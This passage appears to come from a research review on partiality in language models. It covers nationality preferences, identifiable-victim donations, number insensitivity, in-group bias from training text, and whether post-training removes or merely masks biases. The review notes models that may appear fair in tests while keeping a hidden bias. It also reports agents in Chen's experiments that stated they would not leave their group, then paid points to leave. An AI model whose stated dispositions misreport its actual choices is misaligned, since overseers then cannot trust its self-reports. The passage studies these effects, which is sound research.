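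The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the original study, also produces the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which covers models from 2026. It ranks countries according to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its two questions are which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence and which it trusts more to be a force for good, and neither is about lives. A model could trust Norway more than Pakistan and still value a Norwegian life and a Pakistani life equally.

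The dashboard's scores also have a different meaning. They use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means the model is ten times as likely to choose the higher-scoring country as the other. The scores don't measure how many people the model would trade. Each model gives a brief reason before it picks, but the Center for AI Safety switched off the models' longer reasoning. The center asked about each pair once in each order, so a single changed answer can turn a win into a tie.

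### Donations to near and distant children

Raiyan's tenth experiment studied the same question using donations. Raiyan asked the model how much of $5 it would give towards medical treatment, then described either one sick child or a region's health problems in figures. The child was Emily from Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali. Raiyan treats these as near, middle and far from the prompt's implied audience. That audience is never identified, although the prompt is in English and the money is in dollars.

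Across all the models, Emily received an average of $4.08 and Rokia $3.80, a difference of 28 cents (Cohen's d = 0.30). When the text gave only figures, the averages were $2.88 for Appalachia, $2.86 for Moldova and $2.80 for Mali. Distance accounted for 0.6% of the variation in donations, while whether the text described a child or gave figures accounted for 24%.

Raiyan attributes the difference between Emily and Rokia largely to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the near child and $2.76 to the distant one. That model had the steepest gradient, but it can't account for most of the average difference. If all 16 models supplied equal numbers of answers, its $1.77 gap contributes about 11 of the overall 28 cents, and the other 15 models must have favoured the near child by about 18 cents on average. Those 15 include the instruction-tuned Llama models, which gave $5 to every child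 and so could not show a preference.

The three stories differ in urgency. All three children are seven years old, but Rokia weighs 28 pounds, Katya 30 and Emily 35. Five dollars would probably also buy more medical care in Mali than in the United States. A donor who cared only about need and cost would have reason to give more to Rokia, so the preference for Emily is harder to justify.

Other differences in the texts could help explain it. Emily's story mentions that her family can't afford her treatment, which matches the request for money towards medical care, while Rokia's story focuses more on malnutrition. Models may also recognise Rokia from the original experiment.

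The small decline in the other condition may be due entirely to the number of victims rather than to distance. The Appalachia text mentions 50,000 children with serious illnesses, and the Mali text 500,000. In Raiyan's experiment on numbers of victims, a tenfold increase lowered donations by about 14 cents, more than enough to explain the 8-cent difference between the two regions.

Raiyan modelled this experiment on a study by Kogut and Ritov in which identifying a single victim increased help only if the victim was a compatriot. The models didn't follow that pattern. They gave the described child $1.20 more than the statistical victims in Appalachia and $1.00 more in Mali, both large differences.

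### Why the two methods disagree

GPT-4o ranked Americans last, while the 16 models Raiyan tested gave the most to an American child. The results may differ partly because GPT-4o was not among those 16. But the same model could also produce both results, because the two methods involve different tasks.

The exchange-rate prompt elicits the model's own preference between states of the world, while Raiyan's prompt tells it to answer as a person would. In response to Raiyan's prompt, a model may treat the typical participant with five dollars to spare as an American, and predict that an American will give slightly more to an American child. That answer would be a prediction of other people's partiality. The same model, when asked for its own preference, might favour people from poorer countries, which would be a different kind of partiality.

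A forced choice also gives the model less information than Emily's story does. It includes only a nationality and a number, so nationality is the only indication of everything else, including poverty and access to medicine. The story describes Emily as poor, underweight and in danger, so there is much less reason to infer from her nationality that she needs less help than a child in Mali.

The prompts in the exchange-rate experiment also presented two nationalities side by side, which makes the contrast between rich and poor countries easy to notice, while Raiyan's presented one child at a time. Format alone can reverse a preference, as it did for some minority groups in Lukk's benchmark.

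The sizes of the two results are also not comparable. The ten-to-one rate comes from a logarithmic curve, which can turn a moderate tendency in the choices into a large ratio, whereas the 28-cent difference comes from donations that could not exceed $5. Researchers could test which of the differences between the studies matters most by giving the same models both tasks, with and without the instruction to answer as a person would, and stating in every version how poor each person is and what would happen without help.

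## Whether the tendencies come from the training text

A natural explanation for all three tendencies is that models inherit them from people through the text they learn from. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human text carries the tendency.
2. A model trained to predict that text reproduces the tendency.
3. Changing the text changes the tendency.
4. Therefore, the text is the source of the tendency.

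The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If training on hostile text makes a model more hostile, then text can cause hostility, but the hostility the model had before may have come from somewhere else. Much of the favouritism in Chen's agents, for example, came from ten rounds of play in the prompt, with no change to their training text.

### What human text contains

Direct evidence supports the first premise for in-group bias. Hu and colleagues found that "we" sentences were warmer and "they" sentences harsher in web text as well as in models.

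For insensitivity to numbers, the best evidence comes from the news. Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, collected about 118,000 news articles and Reddit comments that mentioned a number of deaths. They scored the tone of each text with a list of nearly 14,000 words that people had rated from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant):

V = Σ nⱼvⱼ / Σ nⱼ

Here nⱼ is how often word j appears in the text and vⱼ is its rating. The researchers left out the numbers and the phrases about death, so the score reflects the surrounding language.

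In both news collections, articles that mentioned 10 to 99 deaths used the most negative language. Articles that mentioned 1,000 or more were less negative than those that mentioned one to nine. Reddit comments showed no such pattern in overall tone, perhaps because many were exaggerated claims that "millions" would die. In all three collections, though, words expressing fear and anger were less common near the largest numbers than near the smallest.

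This fits psychophysical numbing, but tone is an indirect measure of how much a writer values lives. An article that mentions thousands of deaths may be about history or policy, and such articles tend to use calmer words than a report of a shooting. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture the writer's emotion or reason for writing.

The evidence that a tendency comes from the training text is thinnest for the identifiable-victim effect. Small and colleagues mention appeals that raised £275,000 for Ali Abbas, a wounded Iraqi boy whose case was widely covered in the European news, and more than $48,000 for a dog adrift on a ship near Hawaii. Stories like these are probably in the training text. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) analyses over 14,000 articles from the first year of the war in Gaza. In the *New York Times*, the BBC and CNN, Israeli victims were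 more likely to appear as identifiable individuals, while Palestinian victims appeared mainly as undifferentiated groups. A model trained on this coverage could learn to link a victim's nationality with whether they are described as an individual.

The first premise requires that human text treat one identified person's need as more important than the equal need of many, and neither source shows this. The news study by Bhatia and colleagues can't show it either, because its smallest category groups single deaths with tolls of up to nine.

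### What models learn from predicting text

The second premise is best tested on base models, because a post-trained model may have acquired a tendency during post-training. Almost all the base models that Hu and colleagues tested generated sentences with in-group bias. The only usable evidence on the identifiable-victim effect comes from the larger of Raiyan's two base models, which gave more to the identified child.

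The evidence on insensitivity to numbers also comes from only one base model, and it covers only amounts of money. Marks and Vollberg gave a version of their gambling task to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The exponent relating the model's ratings to the amounts was about 0.07, so its rating for the largest amount was only about 1.3 times as strong as its rating for the smallest. The ratings were therefore strongly compressed before any post-training.

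Marks and Vollberg treat the result as preliminary. It comes from an earlier round of data collection, in which the prompts had missing spaces and didn't state the 50% chance of winning. The provider withdrew the model before the main round, so Marks and Vollberg couldn't repeat the test with corrected prompts. Removing 269 suspect ratings, most of which repeated the amount in the question, changed little. But we would also expect an exponent close to zero from a model that filled in a typical number for "happy" or "unhappy", largely regardless of the amount.

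Like most of the post-trained models, and unlike people, the base model rated wins more strongly than equal losses. For £5, the ratings were about 41 and 32 points out of 50. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model learned this from language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones. If they are right, a bias learned from human text can differ from the human bias in size, or even in direction.

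Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, with that of later instruction data. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, including in-group bias. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had trained on two common datasets supported this finding.

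This is good evidence that much of the pattern depends on pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Itzhak and colleagues note that pretraining the same model on different text would show the role of pretraining, but they call this costly and unrealistic. Their main comparison also combines all 32 biases, so in-group bias might not follow the general pattern.

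Itzhak and colleagues also found that their pretrained models barely showed some of the biases. They report scores before and after instruction tuning for three biases, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.09 before tuning and from −0.32 to 0.53 after it. They propose that pretraining creates a latent bias that later training brings out. This makes the second premise harder to test, because a base model that shows no bias could still be the source of one.

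### Training models on partisan tweets

The strongest causal evidence is for in-group bias. In their second study, Hu and colleagues further trained 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The models went through the tweets once, learning only to predict the next word. The researchers then repeated the test with "We are" and "They are".

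| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | 86% | 361% |
| Increase in the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" | 82% | 550% |

As before, these percentages refer to odds. If 12% of "we" sentences were negative both before and after training on the tweets, about 20% of "they" sentences would be negative before training and 47% after. Both kinds of sentences became less positive, but "they" sentences changed more. One Republican version of GPT-2 generated the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

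The researchers next changed the tweets. They found every sentence containing a word such as "we" or "they" and used a second program to score its tone. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the full set of tweets and on six reduced sets, which left out half or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both.

Removing half of these sentences made little difference. Removing all of one kind lowered both biases further, and removing all of both kinds brought them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it. In-group solidarity almost disappeared. This supports the third premise, because the only deliberate difference between the versions was which sentences were in the training text.

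Removing the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences left "we" sentences that were neutral or negative and "they" sentences that were neutral or positive. The filtered tweets therefore favored the out-group instead of being neutral, which may explain why solidarity fell so far. None of the seven versions removed the same number of sentences at random, so it is also unclear how much of the drop came from having less partisan text overall.

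### Why further training is only a stand-in

Hu and colleagues would have preferred to train models from scratch on text without these biases, but this was too expensive. When a model is instead trained further on tweets, the tweets come last in training and are all of one kind, so they probably affect its sentences more than they would if they were scattered through the large, varied collection used in pretraining. The model may also have learned mainly to continue "They are" as a partisan tweet would. This would change the kind of document it predicts, but not necessarily how it treats groups in other tasks.

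The filtering experiment shows that biased text can add to GPT-2's bias and that filtering can prevent the increase, but it doesn't show where the original bias came from. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of a small model from scratch, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without the warm "we" and hostile "they" sentences. This should be affordable for a model as small as the one in the experiment, which has 124 million parameters.

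Nobody appears to have changed a model's training text and then measured the effect on its donations to identified victims or its response to numbers of lives.

### Training text about animals

One related experiment concerns which beings a model takes into account. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature of the writing, such as whether they used emotion words. They trained one copy of a base model on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 matching passages without it. Each copy then faced 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two ready-made answers. Both answers mentioned the animals' welfare, but only one took the animals' side. The score was:

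preference = average log p(pro-welfare answer) − average log p(other answer)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token of an answer. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive certainty | 0.192 | 0.013* |
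| Moral vocabulary | 0.174 | 0.073 |
| Emotion words | 0.171 | 0.043* |
| Evaluative claims | 0.164 | 0.039* |
| Story structure | 0.162 | 0.029 |
| Severe harm | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Events happening now | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged language | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Writing in the first person made no significant difference to either model.

The wording of training text can therefore change how strongly a model prefers answers that favour animals. This causal effect concerns one part of how broad a model's concern is, but none of the questions involved weighing animals against people or one animal against many. Both models already chose the pro-welfare answer in 48 of 50 cases before the extra training. Most of the training lowered Llama's preference. Its score fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after passages with emotion words and to 0.485 after the matching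 passages without them, so the emotion words only made the drop smaller.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position when its training text asserts one. That doesn't explain the result for certainty very well, because their example, that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal is in a ventilation shaft, isn't a moral position. They acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers used slightly more declarative sentences, while the other answers made more concessions. Training on assertive passages may therefore have favoured assertive answers, regardless of what they said about animals. Brazilek and Dunn think the effects are too robust for sentence style to be the main cause, but they did not balance the answers for style.

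### Recognising a famous experiment

If a model's training text included Small and colleagues' paper or summaries of it, the model could recognise the Rokia experiment and give the answer that people gave. That answer would still come from the training text, but from descriptions of the bias rather than examples of it. A model that only recognises the experiment might show no such preference when given an unfamiliar charity's appeal.

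Researchers have had the same dispute about the "naming game", an experiment in which pairs of agents earn a reward for choosing the same word, and a whole population gradually settles on one. Ashery and colleagues reported that language models did this spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that this problem may hinder some experiments but denies that it rules out real group dynamics. It cites other results from the naming-game work, including collective biases that emerged from the agents' interactions. This defence doesn't apply to the Rokia experiment, where a single model makes a single decision and could recall the answer.

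Exact recall doesn't explain Raiyan's results well, because the models departed from the published results in both the test of a lesson about the bias and the comparison of one child with eight. They also favoured Emily, who was not in the original paper, but they could have recalled the general finding and applied it to her.

Researchers can check whether a model recognizes an experiment, but no check is conclusive. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them to infer what each study was about. Asking the same question about Rokia's letter would show whether a model can guess its purpose. But a model might guess the purpose only when asked, and not when deciding how much to give.

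As another check, *Machine Spirits* (2026), which repeats a well-known experiment on asset markets, searched the models' explanations for terms that would suggest they recognised the experiment, such as the original researchers' names. OpenAI's o3 mentioned one of the researchers, Hommes, and used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 explanations. But it used "laboratory" while working out how to maximise its earnings, and most of the other terms found appeared only once or twice, so the word count alone would have exaggerated the problem. The search can also miss a model that recognises an experiment without mentioning it.

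### Reacting to wording instead of content

A model may also respond to familiar wording rather than to the meaning of a new prompt. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and editing a few words in each so that its meaning changed a lot. Four models and 374 people then rated the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table gives average ratings before and after the change for four scenarios.

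| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner (key) | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour (mosquito) | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

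On the original scenarios, the models' ratings were almost identical to people's, with correlations of at least 0.97. After the changes, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini.

The paper's title is broader than this evidence. The models are old, their responses differed considerably, and newer ones may interpret such sentences more accurately. But the experiment shows that close agreement with people on published materials can disappear when the meaning changes but most of the words stay the same. That weakens the second premise, since a model can reproduce people's answers without having learned the judgement behind them.

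Insensitivity to numbers may also have another explanation. Changing 100 children to 100,000 alters very little of a prompt, so a model that reacts mainly to the overall wording would give similar answers for reasons unrelated to the numbing seen in people. GPT-4o mini, which reacted least to the changed scenarios, was also the least sensitive to amounts of money in Marks and Vollberg's study. This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tasks.

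### A test that could separate the explanations

A first step would be to compare Rokia's letter with new appeals that have the same structure but a different charity, disaster, sum of money and style. The need and the benefit would be equal for the identified and the statistical victims. A third version would keep Rokia's letter almost unchanged but state that another donor has already paid for everything she needs. The explanations predict different results:

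| Explanation | New appeals | Rokia's needs already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited tendency | Identified victim still gets more | Gifts to Rokia fall |
| Recognition of the experiment | Preference disappears | Gifts to Rokia change little |
| Reaction to wording | Preference weakens as the wording becomes less familiar | Gifts to Rokia change little |

Testing a model on new appeals would not rule out the possibility that it remembers the general finding and applies it to any identified victim. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the training text. They could train four copies of a small model from scratch, with every combination of including or omitting writing about the identifiable-victim effect and sympathetic stories about single victims. If the preference for identified victims disappeared only when the writing about the effect was missing, the models had been recalling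 the finding, and if it disappeared only when the stories were missing, they had learned the tendency from ordinary writing.

Small base models may fail at the donation task, as Raiyan's smaller one often did. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the probabilities each copy assigns to a large and a small donation, much as Brazilek and Dunn did with ready-made answers.

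## Whether post-training removes, hides or strengthens the tendencies

Most people only use language models that have had post-training, which could change the tendencies a model learned from its pretraining text. Post-training could remove a tendency such as in-group bias, so that the model treats groups alike however the question is asked. It could hide the tendency, so that the model answers even-handedly in some tests but still has it. Or it could strengthen the tendency, so that the model shows more of it than its base model did.

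### How to tell removal from masking

An even-handed answer to a direct question is equally consistent with post-training having removed the bias or only hidden it. Researchers can tell which happened by changing the question in ways that post-training is less likely to have covered. The table lists four such changes, along with other reasons a bias might seem to appear or disappear.

| Change to the question | If training removed the bias | If training masked it | What could mislead |
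|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, such as a word-association task | Still no bias | Bias appears | Associations may never affect decisions |
| Costly, so that giving uses up the model's own points | Still no bias | Bias may appear, because fairness is no longer free | A model that gives less to everyone has smaller gaps |
| Unfamiliar groups, charities or stories | Still no bias | Bias appears | New details may be good reasons to favour someone |
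| Another identity for the model | Only the bias of the character it plays | Bias that the character doesn't explain | An accurate portrayal of a biased person looks the same |

If post-training strengthens a bias, the model should show a larger bias than its base model on the same question, and the bias should usually survive all four changes. Comparing the model with people can't show that post-training strengthened the bias. Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2025 paper by Cheung and colleagues as evidence that models amplify cognitive biases, but a model that is more biased than people may have been just as biased before post-training. Showing that post-training removed or hid a bias also requires a comparison with the base model, since the bias may never have been there.

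Some earlier results are what we would expect if post-training masks the tendencies. GPT-4 showed no gap between "we" and "they" sentences in the laboratory, but ChatGPT showed one in real conversations. In Lukk's benchmark, models mostly divided money equally when requests differed only in the names, and less equally when the requests also told different stories. Raiyan cites research in which more than 80% of the personas tested brought out biased reasoning, even when the models' surface answers seemed fair. Each result has another possible explanation, listed in the last column of the table: users chose the subjects of the conversations, the stories gave models more to react to, and the biased reasoning may have been part of portraying the personas.

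### Base models and their tuned versions

In a preprint, Hu and colleagues compared three families of base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size, prompting both with only the words "We are" or "They are". In their regression, instruction tuning reduced out-group hostility on average, multiplying its odds ratio by 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.85). It left in-group solidarity nearly unchanged, multiplying its odds ratio by 1.02 (0.93 to 1.10).

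The families differ greatly, which the average does not show. The table gives simple odds ratios calculated from the sentence counts in the preprint's supplement, combining the sizes of each model and without adjusting for length or repetition. The last row adds Google's Gemma 7B, whose tuned version could also respond to the bare words.

| Base model → tuned version | Negative "they" sentences | Hostility | Solidarity |
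|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM → BLOOMZ (four sizes) | 17% → 12% | 2.2 → 1.2 | 1.9 → 1.5 |
| OPT → OPT-IML (two sizes) | 33% → 37% | 1.8 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 2.1 |
| Pythia → Dolly 2.0 (three sizes) | 24% → 24% | 2.0 → 2.1 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B → Gemma 7B-IT | 15% → 13% | 8.4 → 8.9 | 1.6 → 1.1 |

Hostility fell only in the BLOOM family, where solidarity fell too. The small increases in OPT and Pythia could easily be chance. In Gemma, solidarity fell and hostility stayed about the same, which is the opposite of the average result. The finding that instruction tuning lowers hostility therefore depends mostly on BLOOMZ.

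Hu and colleagues also compared base models with preference-tuned ones, which are trained on judgements of which answers are better. The preference-tuned models tended to score lower on both measures. However, only they received the longer prompt, which can lower a score on its own. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an older instruction-tuned model, has a solidarity odds ratio of about 2.7 with the bare words (calculated from its sentence counts) and 1.29 with the longer prompt.

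The supplement allows a fairer comparison for four models, because the researchers gave the longer prompt to versions from before and after preference training. The first number in each pair is the odds ratio after instruction tuning alone, and the second is the ratio after preference training as well.

| Model | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 1.27 → 1.39 | 0.99 → 1.53 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 1.63 → 1.04 | 0.96 → 0.67 |
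| Tulu 2 70B | 1.39 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.79 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.72 → 1.77 | 0.97 → 1.38 |

Both scores fell in the two larger models and rose in the two smaller ones, but only the falls in solidarity are clearly bigger than chance would produce. The same kind of training had different effects on two sizes of one model, which is a reason to doubt any general claim about how preference training affects in-group bias.

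The evidence on the identifiable-victim effect comes from a single pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. In Raiyan's first experiment, the effect was d = 0.47 for the base version and 1.38 for the instruction-tuned version. Raiyan takes this as confirmation that instruction tuning amplifies models' responses to a victim's story.

In dollars, the gap grew much less, from 86 cents for the base model to 99 cents for the tuned one. The value of d nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less, with an implied spread of about 70 cents instead of $1.80. The $5 limit may also hide part of the tuned model's preference.

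The results for the smaller pair, Llama 3 8B, can't be interpreted because the base version often failed to answer in the required format and the tuned version gave $5 to everyone. That leaves one usable pair, from one company, which isn't enough to estimate how much the result would vary between models. Raiyan acknowledges in a footnote that such comparisons are only suggestive.

Raiyan cites two further results as evidence that alignment training strengthens the effect. GPT-OSS-120B showed a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B, and step-by-step instructions increased the effect in some models and reversed it in others. Neither result comes from comparing a model before and after post-training. The two arguments also conflict, because Raiyan treats GPT-OSS-20B as having the same alignment as the larger model in the first but puts it among "less-aligned or reasoning-specialized models" in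 the second.

DeepSeek's models are a better clue that different kinds of post-training have different effects. The company built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model, but trained R1 to reason at length. V3 gave the child 71 cents more than the statistical victims and favoured the child at both temperatures. R1 gave the child 30 cents less and didn't favour the child at either temperature. Raiyan did not test the base model, so it isn't clear whether V3's training raised the effect, R1's training lowered it, or both. The other reasoning models showed no consistent reversal, so the details of the training probably matter.

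No comparable pair exists for insensitivity to numbers. Marks and Vollberg tested only one base model, and its exponent was within the range they found for post-trained models, so it is unknown whether post-training makes the compression better or worse.

### Stated impartiality and actual choices

Post-training might teach a model to endorse impartiality without changing whom it favours. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure what 15 chat and instruction-tuned models endorse. The scale has nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, or helping others as much as possible regardless of who they are. One example is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could greatly help others. The other four concern instrumental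 harm, such as accepting the deaths of innocent people if more people survive overall.

Models often give different ratings when the options appear in a different order. Marraffini and colleagues therefore wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They asked each question ten times per version and averaged the answers, excluding results from models whose answers repeatedly contradicted each other.

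They conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. Ten of the 14 models with usable answers scored significantly above the public's average of 3.65 on impartial beneficence. But the highest scores came mainly from small models, such as Gemma 1.1 7B (6.14) and Falcon 7B (5.84). GPT-4 (3.64) was almost exactly at the public's average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) and Claude 3 Opus (3.13) were significantly below it. Since 4 is the neutral point, these three models leaned slightly against the impartial beneficence statements.

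Gemma's average for instrumental harm was only 2.42, so the small models were not simply agreeing with everything. But the benchmark includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training produced the endorsement. All the models are now old, and newer ones may answer differently.

Marraffini and colleagues did not test whether endorsement predicts choices, but two of their models also appear in Raiyan's experiments and can be roughly compared. Llama 3 8B strongly endorsed impartial beneficence (5.49), but it gave $5 to every cause, so its donations can't show whom it would favour. Llama 3 70B was neutral (4.01) and clearly favoured the identified child. Two models are too few to reveal a relationship. The questionnaire also measures something different from the donation task, since a person can reject the duty to give away spare money and still divide a fixed sum impartially.

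Moral dilemmas test partiality more closely. In one set of variations, Sauter and Schirmer replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a member of "your family", and kept the available actions the same. Most of the 22 post-trained models became more willing to break a moral rule. Models that strictly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's answers about strangers poorly predicted how much a family tie would change them.

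Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. A close relationship moved people's answers by 12 percentage points, more than emotional details or a description of the benefits did. Most models responded more strongly to the benefits. This could mean that post-training has weakened partiality towards family more than concern for consequences, but the experiment can't show that because it didn't include base models. A model also has no family, so when a prompt mentions "your family", it may be answering as the person in the story, who has special obligations to relatives.

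Indirect tests reveal biases that direct questions could miss. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a word-association test in medical contexts. The average score over 12,000 results was 0.38, where 0 means no bias. Race had the highest average of the six categories, at 0.61. DeepSeek-Chat (0.47) and GPT-4o (0.45) were more biased than the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B (0.22).

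Safety training had not removed these stereotyped associations, which is what we would expect if training only hides such tendencies. But the test measures stereotypes about social groups, not loyalty to a group the model belongs to. Larger models may also score higher because they know more about the stereotypes in human writing. To show that training hides the bias, researchers would need to find that the associations influence a decision the model claims to make impartially.

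### Hidden loyalty or conformity

In Chen's experiments, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in live play but favoured its own group after seeing a history in which groups favoured themselves. One possible explanation is masking. OpenAI's training may have taught the model to look fair without removing an existing in-group bias, which the history then brought out.

But Astra favoured the other group just as readily after the opposite history, as we would expect if it were conforming rather than hiding a loyalty. Reversing the cue is a useful check for any suspected masking, because a model that follows the cue in either direction may have no preference of its own.

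Chen's experiments on conflict support the same conclusion. In one, the rival group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Astra's ratings of how strongly it identified with its own group relative to the other rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to 6. It also gave better treatment to the members it knew. But it showed no favouritism towards members it had never met, however severe the attacks. A hidden loyalty to the group should have extended to them too.

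The ratings were also a poor guide to whether agents would stay. In a version with a neutral third group, every Astra agent gave up three of its ten points to leave when the rival group attacked. Several other models had stated that they would not leave, then gave up points to do so. These agents claimed more loyalty than they acted on. Researchers who look for masking usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will claim to be fair and then act with bias.

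Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to explain, because it copied generosity towards the other group far more than favouritism towards its own. Conformity alone would produce shifts of similar size in both directions, and a hidden loyalty would produce a larger shift towards its own group. Repayment doesn't explain the difference either, because Opus rewarded an outsider who had been generous to it but barely rewarded its own group when that group had been generous.

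Anthropic's training may have made Opus reluctant to favour its own side but left it free to copy generosity towards others. If so, training added a preference that works against in-group bias, rather than removing or hiding the bias. But the other Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, followed both histories strongly, so it is hard to attribute Opus's reluctance to Anthropic's training in general. Opus 5.5 and Astra also have no public base versions, so outside researchers can't check what either model did before post-training.

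Conformity can cause as much harm as a hidden bias. If a few biased agents wrote to a log that Astra agents also read, the Astra agents might adopt the favouritism and pass it on. A test of Astra alone, or of a group of new Astra agents, would show only even splits.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a hidden tendency in a model's internal activity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does this for generosity in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using sparse autoencoders, which express that activity as a combination of many features. These features often correspond to recognisable ideas.

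The researchers selected the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts for the dictator game. They then ran the generous prompt again, but replaced the values of some features with those from the selfish prompt.

The effect depended on which features were replaced. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number of features linked to quick associations lowered it by only 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. Replacing features linked to positive or negative feelings also had little effect. In this task, the model's giving depended more on something like a strategy than on anything like emotion.

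The researchers next combined the features into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it in other games. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when they pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when they pushed towards selfishness. The same intervention hardly changed its numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it was not just making every number larger or smaller.

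With no persona, the model gave away 46.4% of its money in the dictator game, nearly as much as when the prompt made it generous. The features for selfish choices were still present, and the researchers could activate them. This doesn't show that post-training had hidden a selfish disposition, because a model needs to represent selfishness to write a convincing selfish character, whether or not it is inclined to be selfish itself. For the same reason, the internal direction that Sauter and Schirmer used to raise or lower models' sensitivity to the context of a dilemma doesn't show that post-training had hidden a disposition.

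Applying the method to a base model and its tuned version would properly test for masking. Researchers could find the features that make the base model give more to its own group, then check them in the tuned model. If the features still responded to group membership but no longer affected allocations, that would be strong evidence of masking, especially if reconnecting them restored the bias. If they no longer responded at all, removal would be more likely. A similar comparison for identified victims could start with the representations of distress that, according to Raiyan, Anthropic has found to influence models' behaviour.

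In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a small Llama model's preferences directly. They retrained it to match the choices between outcomes made by a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played people from different backgrounds. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and that the change carried over to new choices.

The result shows that further training can shift a broad set of stated preferences. It doesn't show whether the old preferences are gone, because a model could learn to give the assembly's answers to this kind of question but otherwise behave as before. A stronger test would have the retrained model divide money or rank applicants without asking for its preferences. The assembly is also a questionable standard, since its members were citizens simulated by a model and may have had that model's biases.

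### What developers should aim for

There is little disagreement that removing insensitivity to numbers would improve models, because hardly anyone defends the view that a death matters less when many other people are dying. Whether models would be better without partiality towards particular people or groups is more controversial.

One view is that models should be impartial. Utilitarians hold that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, however distant they are, personally or geographically, from the person deciding, but the case for impartial models doesn't depend on utilitarianism. People can justify favouring their families by pointing to shared lives, promises and gratitude, and a model has none of these ties to a country or a family. A widely used model also makes the same kind of decision many times, so its partiality would disadvantage the same group every time, whereas different people's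 loyalties may partly cancel out.

The objection is that an impartial assistant could be a bad one. A parent who asks how to pay for a child's music lessons doesn't want to be told to give the money to strangers in greater need. Many philosophers also regard duties to family and friends as real moral reasons. If they are right, a model that ignored those duties would be making a mistake.

Others want models to share ordinary human partiality. Marraffini and colleagues measure how far models' answers to their questionnaire depart from the public's, without assuming that any answer is correct. The argument for this standard is that people can more easily trust and correct a system whose moral judgements resemble their own. Raiyan worries that training could remove a bias and leave a model that reasons in strictly utilitarian terms, with no empathy for individual stories.

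This standard requires developers to choose which human judgements to copy. Human partiality includes devotion to one's children, but also prejudice and the favouritism Tajfel found people show towards their own group even when the groups are meaningless. The public average in Marraffini and colleagues' comparison comes from 282 people, most of whom had attended college. A later survey of more than 15,000 people in Latin America found similar averages, but averages can hide deep disagreement.

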